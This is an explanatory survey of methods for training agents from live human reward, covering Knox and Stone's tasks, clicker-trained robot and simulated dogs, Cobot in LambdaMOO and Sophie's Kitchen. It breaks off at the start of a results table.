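# Training agents with live human reward: TAMER, COACH and related methods

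## How a person trains an agent with live reward

In training with live human reward, a human trainer watches an agent (a computer program or robot) as it acts, and sends a positive signal when it does well and a negative one when it does badly. The agent adjusts its behaviour as the signals come in. The trainer must be able to tell good performance from bad, but doesn't have to write code or be good at the task. Researchers have used the method on Tetris, a simulated kitchen, physical robots and a text-based online social world.

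Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, ran sessions of this kind at the University of Texas at Austin. In one of their two tasks, the trainer watches a small simulated car at the bottom of a valley between two steep hills. The car has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The trainer presses one key to send a positive signal and another to send a negative one, and the experimenters don't explain how the car learns. About every 150 milliseconds, the car itself picks whether to accelerate left, accelerate right, or do neither.

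Knox and Stone assumed that a person needs at least 0.2 seconds to respond to what is on the screen, so by the time a press approving one action arrives, the car has started at least one more, and perhaps several. The press doesn't identify which action the person approved of.

Trainers don't press a button after most actions, and their silence is hard to interpret. The trainer may be content or distracted, or, as Knox and Stone pointed out, may have quit because the result was satisfactory. Some researchers count silence as zero. Others tell trainers what it will mean. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the experimenters told trainers that the agent would treat silence as approval, or as disapproval. A different interface can remove the silence. In *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer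 hovers a mouse over a window to give a continuously varying score, and the agent receives a value at every step.

### The vocabulary, on a small grid

The methods all borrow their concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. These concepts are easier to see in a slower task, such as the one in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014). People recruited online taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 cells. Each trainer first steered the frog to the water three times with the arrow keys. After that, the trainer could only press "/" to reward the frog or "z" to punish it, and the screen flashed blue or red to confirm. Trainers learned from an instruction video that rapid presses made a stronger signal and that small delays were no problem. Each press counted as +1 or −1,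 but trainers were not told these values. The frog moved once every 800 milliseconds.

The *state* is the agent's situation, here the cell the frog is in. An *action* is a move the agent can choose, here up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall leaves the frog in place. A *state-action pair* is a state and the action the agent took in it. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "turn left at the end of this corridor".

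In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program computes the reward. We call this *task reward*, or r, to distinguish it from the trainer's signal, h. A simple task reward for the frog would be 0 for the move that reaches the water and −1 for every other move. The *return* is the sum of future rewards. The shortest route from the start takes 19 moves, so the best possible return from there is −18. An agent that maximises return will therefore look for the shortest route without anyone describing it.

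Most algorithms shrink distant rewards. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each further step into the future, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward received now. With γ = 1 it counts in full, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

Two more quantities matter later. The *action value*, Q, is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. The *advantage* is how much better an action is than what the current policy would get on average in that state. Suppose the frog is two moves from the water, with no discounting. Its policy is perfect everywhere else, but in this cell it tosses a coin to choose between stepping towards the water and bumping into a wall. Stepping forward gives a reward of −1, and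 the next move reaches the water with a reward of 0, so Q is −1. Bumping into the wall also gives −1 but leaves the frog in the same cell, facing the same coin toss. The average return from the cell is −2, so Q for bumping into the wall is −3. The advantage is therefore +1 for stepping forward and −1 for bumping into the wall.

Once the frog has learned to always step forward, the action value of that step is still −1. But its advantage has dropped to 0, because the step is no longer better than what the frog usually does.

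*Credit assignment* means deciding which past actions deserve a reward. If a program gave a reward only at the water, the agent would have to spread that single reward over the whole walk, including the detours. A trainer who reacts within a second or so narrows the candidates to the last few moves, but the agent still has to work out which of them the reward was for. If the frog turns the right corner and then takes one more step into a dead end before the trainer presses the key, the press could be for either move.

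### The problem without a reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, a reward function R, a discount factor γ and a distribution D of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

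Knox and Stone (2009) remove the reward function from this structure and call the result an MDP\R, a notation they borrow from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. The agent still receives a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and picks an action in each. Instead of r, it occasionally receives positive and negative numbers h₁, h₂, … that correlate with the trainer's assessment of recent state-action pairs. It has to use these to find the best policy π: S → A, according to a performance measure that the trainer understands but the agent is not given.

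Knox and Stone deleted R because a reward function, together with the rest of the MDP, already fixes which policies are optimal, and they wanted the trainer alone to decide that. There is also a practical reason to leave R out. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that for many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true reward function may not exist when the goal is a matter of taste.

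The definition assumes very little about h. The signals need only correlate with the trainer's opinion, and *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, a short statement of the same problem, specifies that the correlation is positive. The definition doesn't specify how recent "recent" is. It includes a performance measure mainly because experimenters need a fixed way to compare algorithms. A person training a household robot would have only their own satisfaction to go by.

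### Showing, taking over, comparing

A key press carries very little information because it indicates neither a better action nor the reason for the feedback. Other kinds of human input carry more, but they usually take more effort from the person.

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) sorts the ways of teaching an agent into telling, showing and rewarding. Telling means giving advice, such as a rule for what to do under a certain condition. Advice carries a lot of information, but the trainer has to know what went wrong and express the advice in a form the agent can use. In showing, or *demonstration*, the person performs the task, often by remote control, and the agent records state-action pairs to copy. In the grid, a demonstration identifies the right move among four, while a negative reward rules out only one.

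The drawback of demonstration is that the person must be able to do the task. Some robots have more moving parts than a simple controller can handle, and flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Judging takes less skill, just as a sports coach can improve an athlete's game without being able to match it. The judgement must still be accurate, though, and knowing the goal of a task doesn't guarantee that. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) likewise distinguish demonstrators from advisers by whether they execute the task. They also divide feedback into evaluative feedback, which grades an action, and corrective feedback, which also supplies the action the agent should have taken. Live reward, in the sense used here, is evaluative only.

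In a *takeover*, the person lets the agent run and seizes control when it goes wrong. In *PAKT* (2026), the supervisor holds down a button to pause the robot's policy, then moves the robot with a hand controller or by guiding it physically. The system logs the episode as corrective data and trains on it afterwards. A takeover is a short demonstration given at the point where the agent needs one. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, objects that such methods demand constant vigilance, so fatigue, delay and cost limit how long training can go on. Much the same applies when a person gives live reward by pressing the "/" and "z" keys.

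In *comparisons of recorded clips*, the trainer sees two short clips of the agent's behaviour side by side and picks the better one. Since the choice applies to a whole clip, reaction time does not matter. Most people now mean this method when they speak of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique used to train chatbots. Metz and colleagues note that many writers use the general name for this one form of it. Live reward is an older and narrower method in which one person judges what one agent has just done.

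### What does a press of the button mean?

The formal problem does not specify how the agent should use a signal such as +1 from the trainer. Zhang and colleagues count interpreting this signal correctly among the main challenges of the approach. Researchers have proposed five interpretations, and each leads to a different algorithm.

- A press is reinforcement in the animal trainer's sense, and the behaviour it follows becomes more likely to recur.
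- A press is a quantity of reward, like points in a game, and the agent should act so as to collect as much of it as possible over time.
- A press is a label on the action just taken, a grade in which the trainer has already allowed for the consequences, so the agent need only predict grades and choose the action with the highest (the reading behind the system called TAMER).
- A press is a verdict relative to current behaviour, meaning "better than what you usually do here" (the reading behind COACH).
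- A press is evidence, sometimes mistaken, about which action is correct, as Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed with their method Advise.

These are five distinct ideas, as the earlier example of the frog two moves from the water shows. The trainer rewards the step forward a dozen times, then sees that the frog has learned the step and stops giving reward.

When a trainer stops rewarding a step, the trainer means the same thing in every case, but the effect depends on how the agent treats the feedback. If the agent collects reward and counts silence as zero, a step that used to bring +1 now brings nothing, so the agent has a reason to try something else. If it treats presses as labels and ignores silence, it keeps predicting +1 for the step and keeps taking it. If it treats presses as relative feedback, silence is expected, because the step's advantage has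 fallen to zero and there is nothing left to correct. If it treats presses as evidence, it still has twelve recorded presses in favor of the step, and the lack of a thirteenth does not count against it. Under plain reinforcement, silence does not strengthen the habit further, and it is unclear how long the habit will last.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify these methods. Zhang and colleagues divide them into methods that treat feedback as something like a reward and methods that treat it as something like a value, and they put Advise in the first group. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) instead describes Advise as treating feedback as direct labels on the policy, as do Griffith and colleagues. Najar and Chetouani distinguish methods by whether the human signal alters the reward function, the value function, the policy or the final choice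 of action, and they list methods that feed evaluative signals into each of the first three. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) says the central theoretical lesson of this research is that human feedback is not the kind of reward an MDP contains.

Knox and Stone, in the 2014 paper, separate two objectives that are easy to confuse. The task objective is what the trainer has in mind, such as getting the frog to the water quickly. The learning objective is what the designer has programmed the agent to pursue, for example the largest possible sum of future human reward. Neither the trainer nor the agent has access to the other's objective, so the presses are the only link between them. If the designer has misjudged what people mean by a press, an agent can do very well by its own objective and still fail at the task, and getting better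 at maximising that objective will not help.

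## Clicker training as a model for teaching machines

The idea of treating a button press as reinforcement comes from animal training, and the best argument for it is what animals have learned that way. A trainer can't explain a task to a dog and can send it only one short signal, yet dogs, dolphins and chickens learn to do things on command that they hardly ever do on their own. Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, describe how a journalist from the magazine *LOOK* brought a Dalmatian to the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1952 and challenged him to teach the dog to run up a wall. Skinner used a camera flash as his signal, and in 20 minutes the dog was jumping up the wall.

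If such a simple signal can do that with a dog, it might do the same with a robot. Two research groups built systems on this idea. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) used a robot dog, and Blumberg and colleagues (2002), in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, used an animated dog.

### How a trainer uses the click

A clicker is a small handheld device that makes a short, sharp sound. The sound means nothing to an untrained dog, but food is rewarding without training, so trainers call food a *primary reinforcer*. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe the procedure in their patent, *Training of autonomous robots*. The trainer first clicks and gives a treat, 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone visibly excites the dog. The click is then a *secondary reinforcer*, a signal that strengthens behaviour because it has been paired with food.

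Next the trainer has to get the dog to perform the behaviour, such as spinning clockwise. In *shaping*, the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations. At first the trainer clicks for any slight turn of the head to the right. Once the dog does that consistently, the trainer clicks only when its body starts to turn, and keeps raising the standard until the dog completes the circle. In Kaplan and Oudeyer's account, the trainer gives the treat only at that point, though some trainers insist on giving food after every click, even a mistaken one.

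Trainers can shorten the process by *luring*, which means holding a treat in front of the dog's nose and leading the dog into position. Luring works well for postures and simple movements. Researchers later tried it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

Clicker trainers introduce the spoken command only after the dog has learned to perform the behaviour. Many owners instead repeat "sit" while pushing the dog's hindquarters down. Kaplan and Oudeyer object that the dog then hears the word several times, including while it is still standing, so it cannot tell which part of its behaviour the word refers to.

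Finally, the trainer gives food less often. According to Dorey and Cox, dog trainers typically drop the click once the behaviour is established, then give food after only some correct responses. Zoo trainers keep the click but sometimes leave out the food. There is little evidence on which schedule works best. In *What's in a Click?*, Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020) found one relevant comparison, by Wennmacher, in which dogs learned new responses slightly better when food followed every click than when it followed every second one.

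Two delays separate a behaviour from its reward. The trainer has to notice the behaviour and react, and then the food has to reach the animal. A click removes most of the second delay, which can be long if the animal is across a field or in a pool, but not the first. Delays of a few seconds can greatly slow learning. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos et al., 2020) cites an experiment in which rats with a five-second delay before their reward needed a median of 580 trials to learn a discrimination, while rats that also received an immediate signal predicting the reward needed about 20.

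The click was invented to get around the delay before an animal receives its food. A program trained with a key doesn't have this delay, because a +1 reaches it as soon as the trainer presses the key. The delay that matters here is the trainer's own reaction time, which the click doesn't reduce.

### A robot dog that learned to dig

Researchers had already applied shaping to robots by 1997, when Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky published *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*. They gave a mobile robot "innate" sequences of actions and modelled shaping as editing those sequences. The robot learned several distinct tasks from the same innate behaviour.

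Kaplan and colleagues worked with an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. AIBO came with a large set of pre-programmed behaviours and switched between them according to its programmed drives and its surroundings. Some behaviours, such as chasing a ball, were common, while others, such as special dances, almost never appeared. Kaplan and Oudeyer had first tried waiting for a behaviour to occur and then saying its name, but with many behaviours to name, this took too long.

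The inventors therefore arranged the behaviours in a graph. Each node was a complete behaviour, such as SIT, KICK or DIG, and each link had a probability of moving from one behaviour to another. They also considered describing each behaviour by its features (starting posture, body part involved, purpose) and treating behaviours with similar descriptions as neighbours. They preferred the graph because it gave them better control over the transitions, although it took longer to build.

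The trainer's primary reinforcer, built into the program, was the word "Bravo" or a pat on the head. The secondary reinforcer was the word "good". The robot could learn it as a dog would, through more than 30 pairings with the primary reinforcer. More simply, the trainer could press the robot's front left foot twice to mark the next stimulus as the secondary reinforcer.

When the robot detected "good", it tried behaviours close to the current one in the graph. In the patent's example, the trainer wants it to dig. The robot sits, and the trainer says "good". It then pushes with both front legs from the sitting position, and the trainer stays silent. Next it raises its left front leg as if to wave hello. Digging uses that leg, so the trainer says "good" again. When the robot digs, the trainer says "Bravo" and then gives the command word. The robot either repeats the word and asks for confirmation,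 or blinks and waits to hear it again.

At this stage the program can't distinguish a command to dig from a command to sit, wave and dig, so it links the word to every behaviour that earned a "good" on the way. On the next command the robot tests this by performing SIT-HELLO-DIG. If the trainer rewards it, the program takes the whole sequence as the word's meaning. If not, the robot tries a shorter sequence, and may eventually be left with digging alone. This is a good way to assign credit because the robot gets more evidence from the trainer before settling on an answer. It is practical here because there are only a handful of complete behaviours to test. Testing every subset of recent actions would be impractical for Knox and Stone's simulated car, which acts several times a second.

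In this version, "good" works like "warmer" in a children's game of hide-and-seek, and "Bravo" makes the program record what it has found. "Good" is hardly reinforcement, because the graph is fixed and the word doesn't make any behaviour more likely in future. Kaplan and Oudeyer also describe a variant in which a "good" after a transition raises the probability of that transition. They call this variant harder to implement but much more interesting, and it is closer to what animal trainers mean by reinforcement.

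There is little evidence that any of this worked well. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the method "can be a promising technique" for teaching unusual behaviour and sequences, but the patent contains no training times, success rates or comparison with another method. It does describe a weakness: the trainer's idea of "getting closer" has to match the links in the graph, and people differ about which behaviours are close. For example, a trainer who thinks of digging as something a dog does standing up would not naturally say "good" for sitting.

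### A simulated dog with new movements

Blumberg and colleagues combined clicker training with reinforcement learning techniques so that their animated dog could learn three things together: which situations to distinguish, which movements it could make, and which movement suited which situation. The dog grouped sounds into acoustic patterns, so a trainer could turn any utterance into a command. The program represented movement as a graph of body poses, and a new action was a new path through the graph. The trainer could lure the dog along a path and then reward it. The dog could therefore acquire a movement that nobody had listed in advance, whereas AIBO could only select and chain complete behaviours that programmers had written.

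The program used timing to decide which action to credit for a reward. It credited the action the dog had just performed, and treated sounds from around the start of that action as possible cues for it. Luring needed a special rule because the dog was following a treat and performing another action at the same time. If the dog followed a treat to the floor, the program credited lying down rather than following the lure.

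Blumberg and colleagues demonstrated that the dog could learn vocal cues and new movements, but they did not compare clicker training with another teaching method in a controlled test. The dog learned only single actions. *Sequence Learning by Backward Chaining in Synthetic Characters* later extended a similar virtual dog to detect when reward consistently followed a series of actions, and to learn such sequences from a handful of examples.

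Neither system quite learns from live human reward alone. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox et al., 2013) describes its work as the first successful teaching of a robot "purely by free-form human reward". AIBO came earlier but does not contradict this claim, because its trainer was guiding a search through a graph that already contained most of the solution.

### Does the click make animals learn faster?

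Animals plainly learn from reward, but it is much less clear that the click adds anything. Dorey and Cox searched for studies published up to May 2017 that compared clicker training with a control group. Only one, with dwarf goats, found faster learning. Those goats heard one tone after a correct choice and a different tone after an error, so the error tone may have produced the benefit.

The horse studies that Dorey and Cox reviewed found almost no benefit from adding a sound to the food reward. McCall and Burgin trained 48 horses to press a lever, half with grain alone and half with a buzzer followed by grain, and the buzzer brought no advantage. When they used the buzzer to teach a second task, pressing a flap, the horses that already knew the sound responded more. But both tasks required a push with the nose, and Dorey and Cox suspect that the horses carried over the old habit. Williams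 and colleagues taught horses to touch a traffic cone and also found no benefit from a click.

Smith and Davis (2008) ran a similar cone experiment with pet dogs in their own homes. The clicker didn't shorten training, but the clicker-trained dogs kept touching the cone for longer after the food stopped. But they still heard a click after each touch, so less had changed for them than for the dogs trained on food alone.

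The most careful test used puppies from an animal shelter, chosen because they were unlikely to have had any training. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, in *The click is not the trick* (2021), assigned them at random to food alone, a click followed by food, or the made-up word "chee" followed by food. The puppies had a different task in each of three experiments:

| Task | Puppies analysed | Result |
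|---|---|---|
| Sit for longer and longer | 89 | Food alone beat the spoken word; the clicker fell between them and differed significantly from neither |
| Touch a cone as the trainer moves further away | 75 | No significant difference |
| Touch particular blocks in a row of five | 90 | No significant difference |

The researchers chose the second and third tasks to favour the clicker, which its advocates recommend for work at a distance and for precise behaviour. They also checked whether the food-only puppies in the first experiment had done well because their food came sooner, but it came later, after an average of 3.1 seconds compared with 2.5 seconds with the clicker. The samples were large enough to reliably detect medium effects but not small ones, so a small benefit from the clicker remains possible.

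Some results do favour the click, mostly over a spoken word. McConnell, who writes about dog behaviour, reports a study by Lindsay Wood in which 20 dogs learned to touch a target significantly faster with a click than with the word "good". Paredes-Ramos and colleagues found that miniature pigs learned to fetch in fewer trials with a click than with a word, but the click-trained pigs then made fewer correct choices between objects. Neither study shows that a click with food works better than food alone. A 2025 study of detection dogs by Fradet and colleagues compared the two, and according to a summary by the Behaviorist Book Club, the dogs that heard a click before their food learned the scent faster.

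Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues found a medium effect of clicker training in a meta-analysis of six studies. This does not contradict the negative findings, because the meta-analysis compared clicker training with a period of no training, and so shows only that the combination of clicks, food and shaping works. Their wider review of 34 studies also found that 68 per cent did not clearly report the delay between the behaviour and the signal, which makes it hard to say when a click should help.

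Researchers also disagree about what a click does. Feng, Howell and Bennett (2016), in *How clicker training works*, compared three hypotheses: the click is rewarding in itself, it marks a moment so that the animal remembers what it was doing, or it bridges the wait for food. They judged the first most likely. Dorey and Cox reply that nobody has done the experiments needed to show that the click is rewarding in itself in practical training, where it comes so close to both the behaviour and the food that the three hypotheses are hard to tell apart.

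A laboratory experiment by Williams separated possible explanations for how a signal helps animals learn. Rats chose between two levers and received food after a delay if they chose correctly. A brief tone after every press, right or wrong, didn't help them learn, and neither did a tone that filled the whole delay. A tone that followed only correct presses did help. This suggests that the signal has to distinguish right from wrong, not just draw attention to the moment.

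These studies are consistent with the basic argument for machines, because the puppies in all three groups learned from a simple consequence, which is all the reinforcement interpretation requires. But they don't support copying the click itself, with its two tiers of signal and its charging phase, to speed up learning.

### What a machine lacks

Food is rewarding to a hungry dog whether or not the trainer has a theory of learning, but nothing is rewarding to a program unless its designer makes it so. AIBO's designers could count anything that satisfied one of the robot's drives as a natural reinforcer, but they had also written the drives, and "Bravo" affected the robot only because they had specified what should happen when it was detected. Kaplan and Oudeyer concede that "training" such a robot is really a kind of programming on the spot. One advantage is that a program doesn't get full,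 whereas a click paired only with food probably works less well on a dog that has just eaten. The drawback is that the designer has to write a rule for how reward changes behaviour, which the dog already has from evolution.

Prior association is also optional for a machine. A dog needs 20 to 50 pairings of click and reward because there is no other way to tell it what a click means. AIBO's trainer could replace these pairings with a double press on the robot's foot, and a programmer can do so with a line of code.

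The set of possible behaviours is a more serious difference. Shaping depends on rewarding rough approximations of the target behaviour, and a dog produces these continuously, such as a glance to the right, a half turn or a wobbly circle. AIBO could perform only complete behaviours, and its designers had decided which ones were close to one another. A trainer who wanted it to dig slightly deeper had nothing to reward. Blumberg and colleagues' pose graph eased this restriction but did not remove it, because every new movement still had to pass through poses the designers had provided.

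Thinning, or rewarding a learned behavior less and less often, also carries over badly. Dog trainers usually do this once a trick is well learned, and the dog keeps performing it. Whether a program does the same depends on how its designer has it interpret a missing reward. In its testing phase, AIBO treated a missing reward after SIT-HELLO-DIG as a sign that it had the wrong sequence. If the trainer had started rewarding only some correct performances, the robot would have begun searching for a different sequence.

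## Human reward as a quantity to maximise: Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen

AIBO's designers had to invent a rule for how a reward should change the robot's behaviour. Reinforcement learning already has such rules, so the second reading of a button press, as a quantity to maximise, is the easiest to implement. The programmer replaces the task reward, r, with the trainer's signal, h, and runs a standard algorithm.

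One standard algorithm is *Q-learning*. The agent keeps an estimate of the action value, Q, for every state-action pair, and corrects the estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the action led to, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Sophie's Kitchen, a training game described below, uses α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. If all estimates start at zero and the trainer gives +1 when the agent picks up some flour, the estimate for picking up flour rises to 0.3. The next time the agent turns towards the flour, the estimate for turning rises to about 0.07 without any reward from the trainer, because turning leads to a state where the best action has an estimate of 0.3. Credit passes backwards along a sequence of actions in this way, so an agent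 can learn a long task from rewards for only some of the steps.

Unfortunately, the formula can also lower the estimate when the trainer stays silent. Suppose the agent picks up the flour again and the trainer gives no feedback. If the program counts silence as zero and nothing else of value follows, the estimate drops from 0.3 to 0.21.

### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual mansion that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users talk by typing and act by typing verbs. For example, a user who enters "comfort buster" appears to everyone in the room to be comforting Buster. A software agent called Cobot joined LambdaMOO in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room with five to twenty human users. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how they turned the agent into a reinforcement learner.

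At first Cobot only responded to people. It counted who talked to, hugged or poked whom, and answered questions about these statistics. Users loved this, and soon directed more than 50 of every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot, over twice as many as at the next most popular resident (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*). On 10 May 2000 the researchers released a version that could also act unprompted and that users could reward or punish.

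Cobot had nine such actions. It could stay silent, declare that it wanted to discuss sports, declare that it wanted to discuss politics, or recite a sentence from either the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*. It could also start a "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces something like "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot had one action for starting a roll call with a noun from recent conversation and another for starting one with a verb phrase. Finally, it could comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet") or introduce two users who had never interacted in front of it.

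Users trained Cobot with two new verbs, *reward* and *punish*. The program also accepted some verbs people already used on Cobot to express approval or disapproval, such as *hug* and *spank*, but gave them less weight.

To avoid annoying people, Cobot acted on its own initiative only every few minutes, and the program credited each such action with every signal that arrived before the next one. This window of several minutes was reasonable because a user who liked a remark had ample time to reward it before Cobot made another, though it would be far too long for Knox and Stone's simulated car. But Cobot also responded to people in between, so credit could go to the wrong action. If it announced a roll call, then gave somebody a funny answer and got a hug for it, the program credited the roll call. Isbell and colleagues accepted such errors as noise.

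The researchers also had to decide how to combine feedback from some 250 people. They trained a separate value function for each user on that user's signals alone, and Cobot chose its actions by mixing the policies of the users present. A single shared function would have had to learn from the data that it mattered who was present, and the data were scarce, at fewer than 700 training examples a month. The researchers also expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training, and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

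Each user's state had its own features, including how active the user was, how many of their regular companions were present, and whether anyone had recently held a roll call. The program stored one weight per action for each feature, and a positive weight made the action more likely.

### Why Cobot's average reward fell

By 10 October 2000, Cobot had taken 63,123 actions on its own initiative, and 254 users had rewarded or punished 3,171 of them. About 95% of these actions received no feedback.

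A rising average reward is the usual evidence that a reinforcement learner is succeeding, but Cobot's average reward fell. The average magnitude of the feedback also fell, so users were giving less feedback rather than simply switching from reward to punishment.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and a feature that excited them at first could later irritate them, so the agent was learning preferences that changed over time. The other is that users who got what they wanted stopped responding, so they no longer rewarded right choices or punished occasional mistakes.

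The evidence for the second explanation comes from two dedicated trainers. User M, who produced 594 events, loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose them with probability 0.99. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M entered the room and returned to a more even mixture when User M left. User M's feedback nevertheless declined over the five months. User S's feedback also declined, but User S produced only 69 events and had a milder preference. The policy learned for User S chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all nine actions were equally likely. User M's case is persuasive, and User S's is less so. For nearly everyone else, it is impossible to tell from the log whether silence meant satisfaction or boredom.

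Most users lost interest quickly. Of the 254 users, 218 produced 20 events or fewer and only 15 produced 50 or more. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random, either because the user gave too little feedback or had no consistent preference to learn. There were a few exceptions. User O objected to roll calls mainly when there had been too many of them. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and appeared to want different behaviour there than in the Living Room.

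The researchers gave up on average reward and instead checked whether each learned policy ranked the nine actions in the same order as the user's own rewards did. For User M the agreement was nearly perfect. This is good evidence that the algorithm learned the preferences people expressed, but weaker evidence that they liked the resulting Cobot better, because the check relies on the same rewards that trained the policy and the researchers had no second Cobot, acting at random, for comparison. The experiment also couldn't be repeated with the same community.

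### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Cobot's users could leave at any time, and nobody had told them what Cobot should learn. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab also studied human reward as a quantity to maximise, but under more controlled conditions, in a computer game called *Sophie's Kitchen*. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, reports the first experiment.

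Sophie, a simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. She can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, and use one object on another. To bake a cake, she must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions, and the kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, send Sophie back to the start.

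Sophie learned by Q-learning. The trainer dragged the mouse up to make a green bar or down to make a red one, then released the button to send a reward between −1 and +1. Sophie kept acting without waiting for this reward. The program also gave a task reward of −1 for a disaster and −0.04 for every step in which the cake was unfinished, so Sophie did not learn from human reward alone.

Trainers could also click on an object before sending a reward, to tell Sophie that the message was about that object. The program recorded the object as evidence of the trainer's intentions, but the learning algorithm treated the reward like any other.

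Eighteen people took part. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie could bake on her own at the end. All but one taught her the task, though according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, how long it took depended greatly on their strategies. A software error interrupted four participants' sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

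### Rewards for things Sophie hadn't done yet

The instructions described rewards as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. An object reward meant as feedback should concern the object Sophie has just used, but for eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned that object.

Thomaz and colleagues looked for rewards with only one plausible meaning. When Sophie faces the shelf and the bowl or tray on it is empty, she has achieved nothing with that object yet, so a reward for it can hardly be praise. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards. In interviews, many said they had been pointing out the object they wanted Sophie to use next, and some added that this "didn't seem to work".

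Using reward to guide Sophie's next action could not have worked. If Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf for no good reason, and the trainer clicks on the eggs and sends +1 to mean "now take these", Q-learning adds the reward to the value of putting down the flour. Reinforcement learning has long had methods for rewards that arrive late, but its theory does not cover an *anticipatory reward*, which comes before the action it is meant for.

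It is harder to say how often people do this with an ordinary reward button. Clicking on an object is much like pointing at it, so the interface may have encouraged people to give directions. With a single slider and no objects to click, the data would not show that intention.

### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial explanation, that participants gave more praise because she was improving.

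Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons. People may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said they thought praise would teach her better. Or they may have stopped sending negative rewards because these seemed to have no effect. A later experiment gives the first idea some support. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 journal paper by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out when trainers could also direct a reward at the robot itself. If trainers used those rewards for encouragement, their other rewards were closer to a judgement of Sophie's actions.

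An agent that adds up its rewards can't distinguish encouragement from approval of a particular step. If the trainer consistently gives more praise than criticism, the agent may collect more reward by repeating a loop of harmless actions than by finishing the cake, a trap known as a positive circuit.

### Trainers study the agent

Participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session, and many people approached or exceeded one reward per action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, as Isbell's group had observed.

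In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many described Sophie as learning in sudden stages. Q-learning does look like this from outside, since she explored more or less at random and showed what she had learned only after a failure sent her back to the start. Unfortunately, Q-learning benefits most from reward early on, when these trainers were least convinced that it was worth giving.

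Many tried object rewards at first but stopped when they correctly worked out that clicking on an object made no difference.

The two results are compatible. Sophie's trainers had one short session, a definite goal and a payment that depended on reaching it, while Cobot's users had five months and little reason to continue. In both cases, people changed how much reward they gave according to what they thought the agent had learned or could learn, and the program could not account for this.

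### Changing the agent to suit the trainer

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, her doctoral thesis, describes three changes to Sophie that followed from these findings.

The first added a separate channel for guidance. Before each action Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds, during which the trainer could right-click on an object to put a yellow square around it. Sophie then chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Ordinary rewards worked as before. In a simplified version of the task, Thomaz herself trained ten agents with guidance and ten without, and guidance cut the number of actions needed by 39 per cent. Among non-expert trainers the reduction was 55 per cent.

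The second change gave Sophie a new response to negative reward. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an earlier paper with the same title as the thesis, Thomaz and Breazeal point out that under Q-learning a reward has no visible effect until the agent returns to the same state, which can take a very long time. They also thought that a person who gives negative reward usually wants the agent to correct the situation as well as avoid the action in future. So whenever Sophie received a reward below −0.25, she reversed her last action if she could, for example by putting down what she had just picked up. She still updated her value estimates as usual. Thomaz tested this *undo* response online with 97 people.

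| Average per trainer | Feedback only | With guidance | Feedback only (online) | With undo (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
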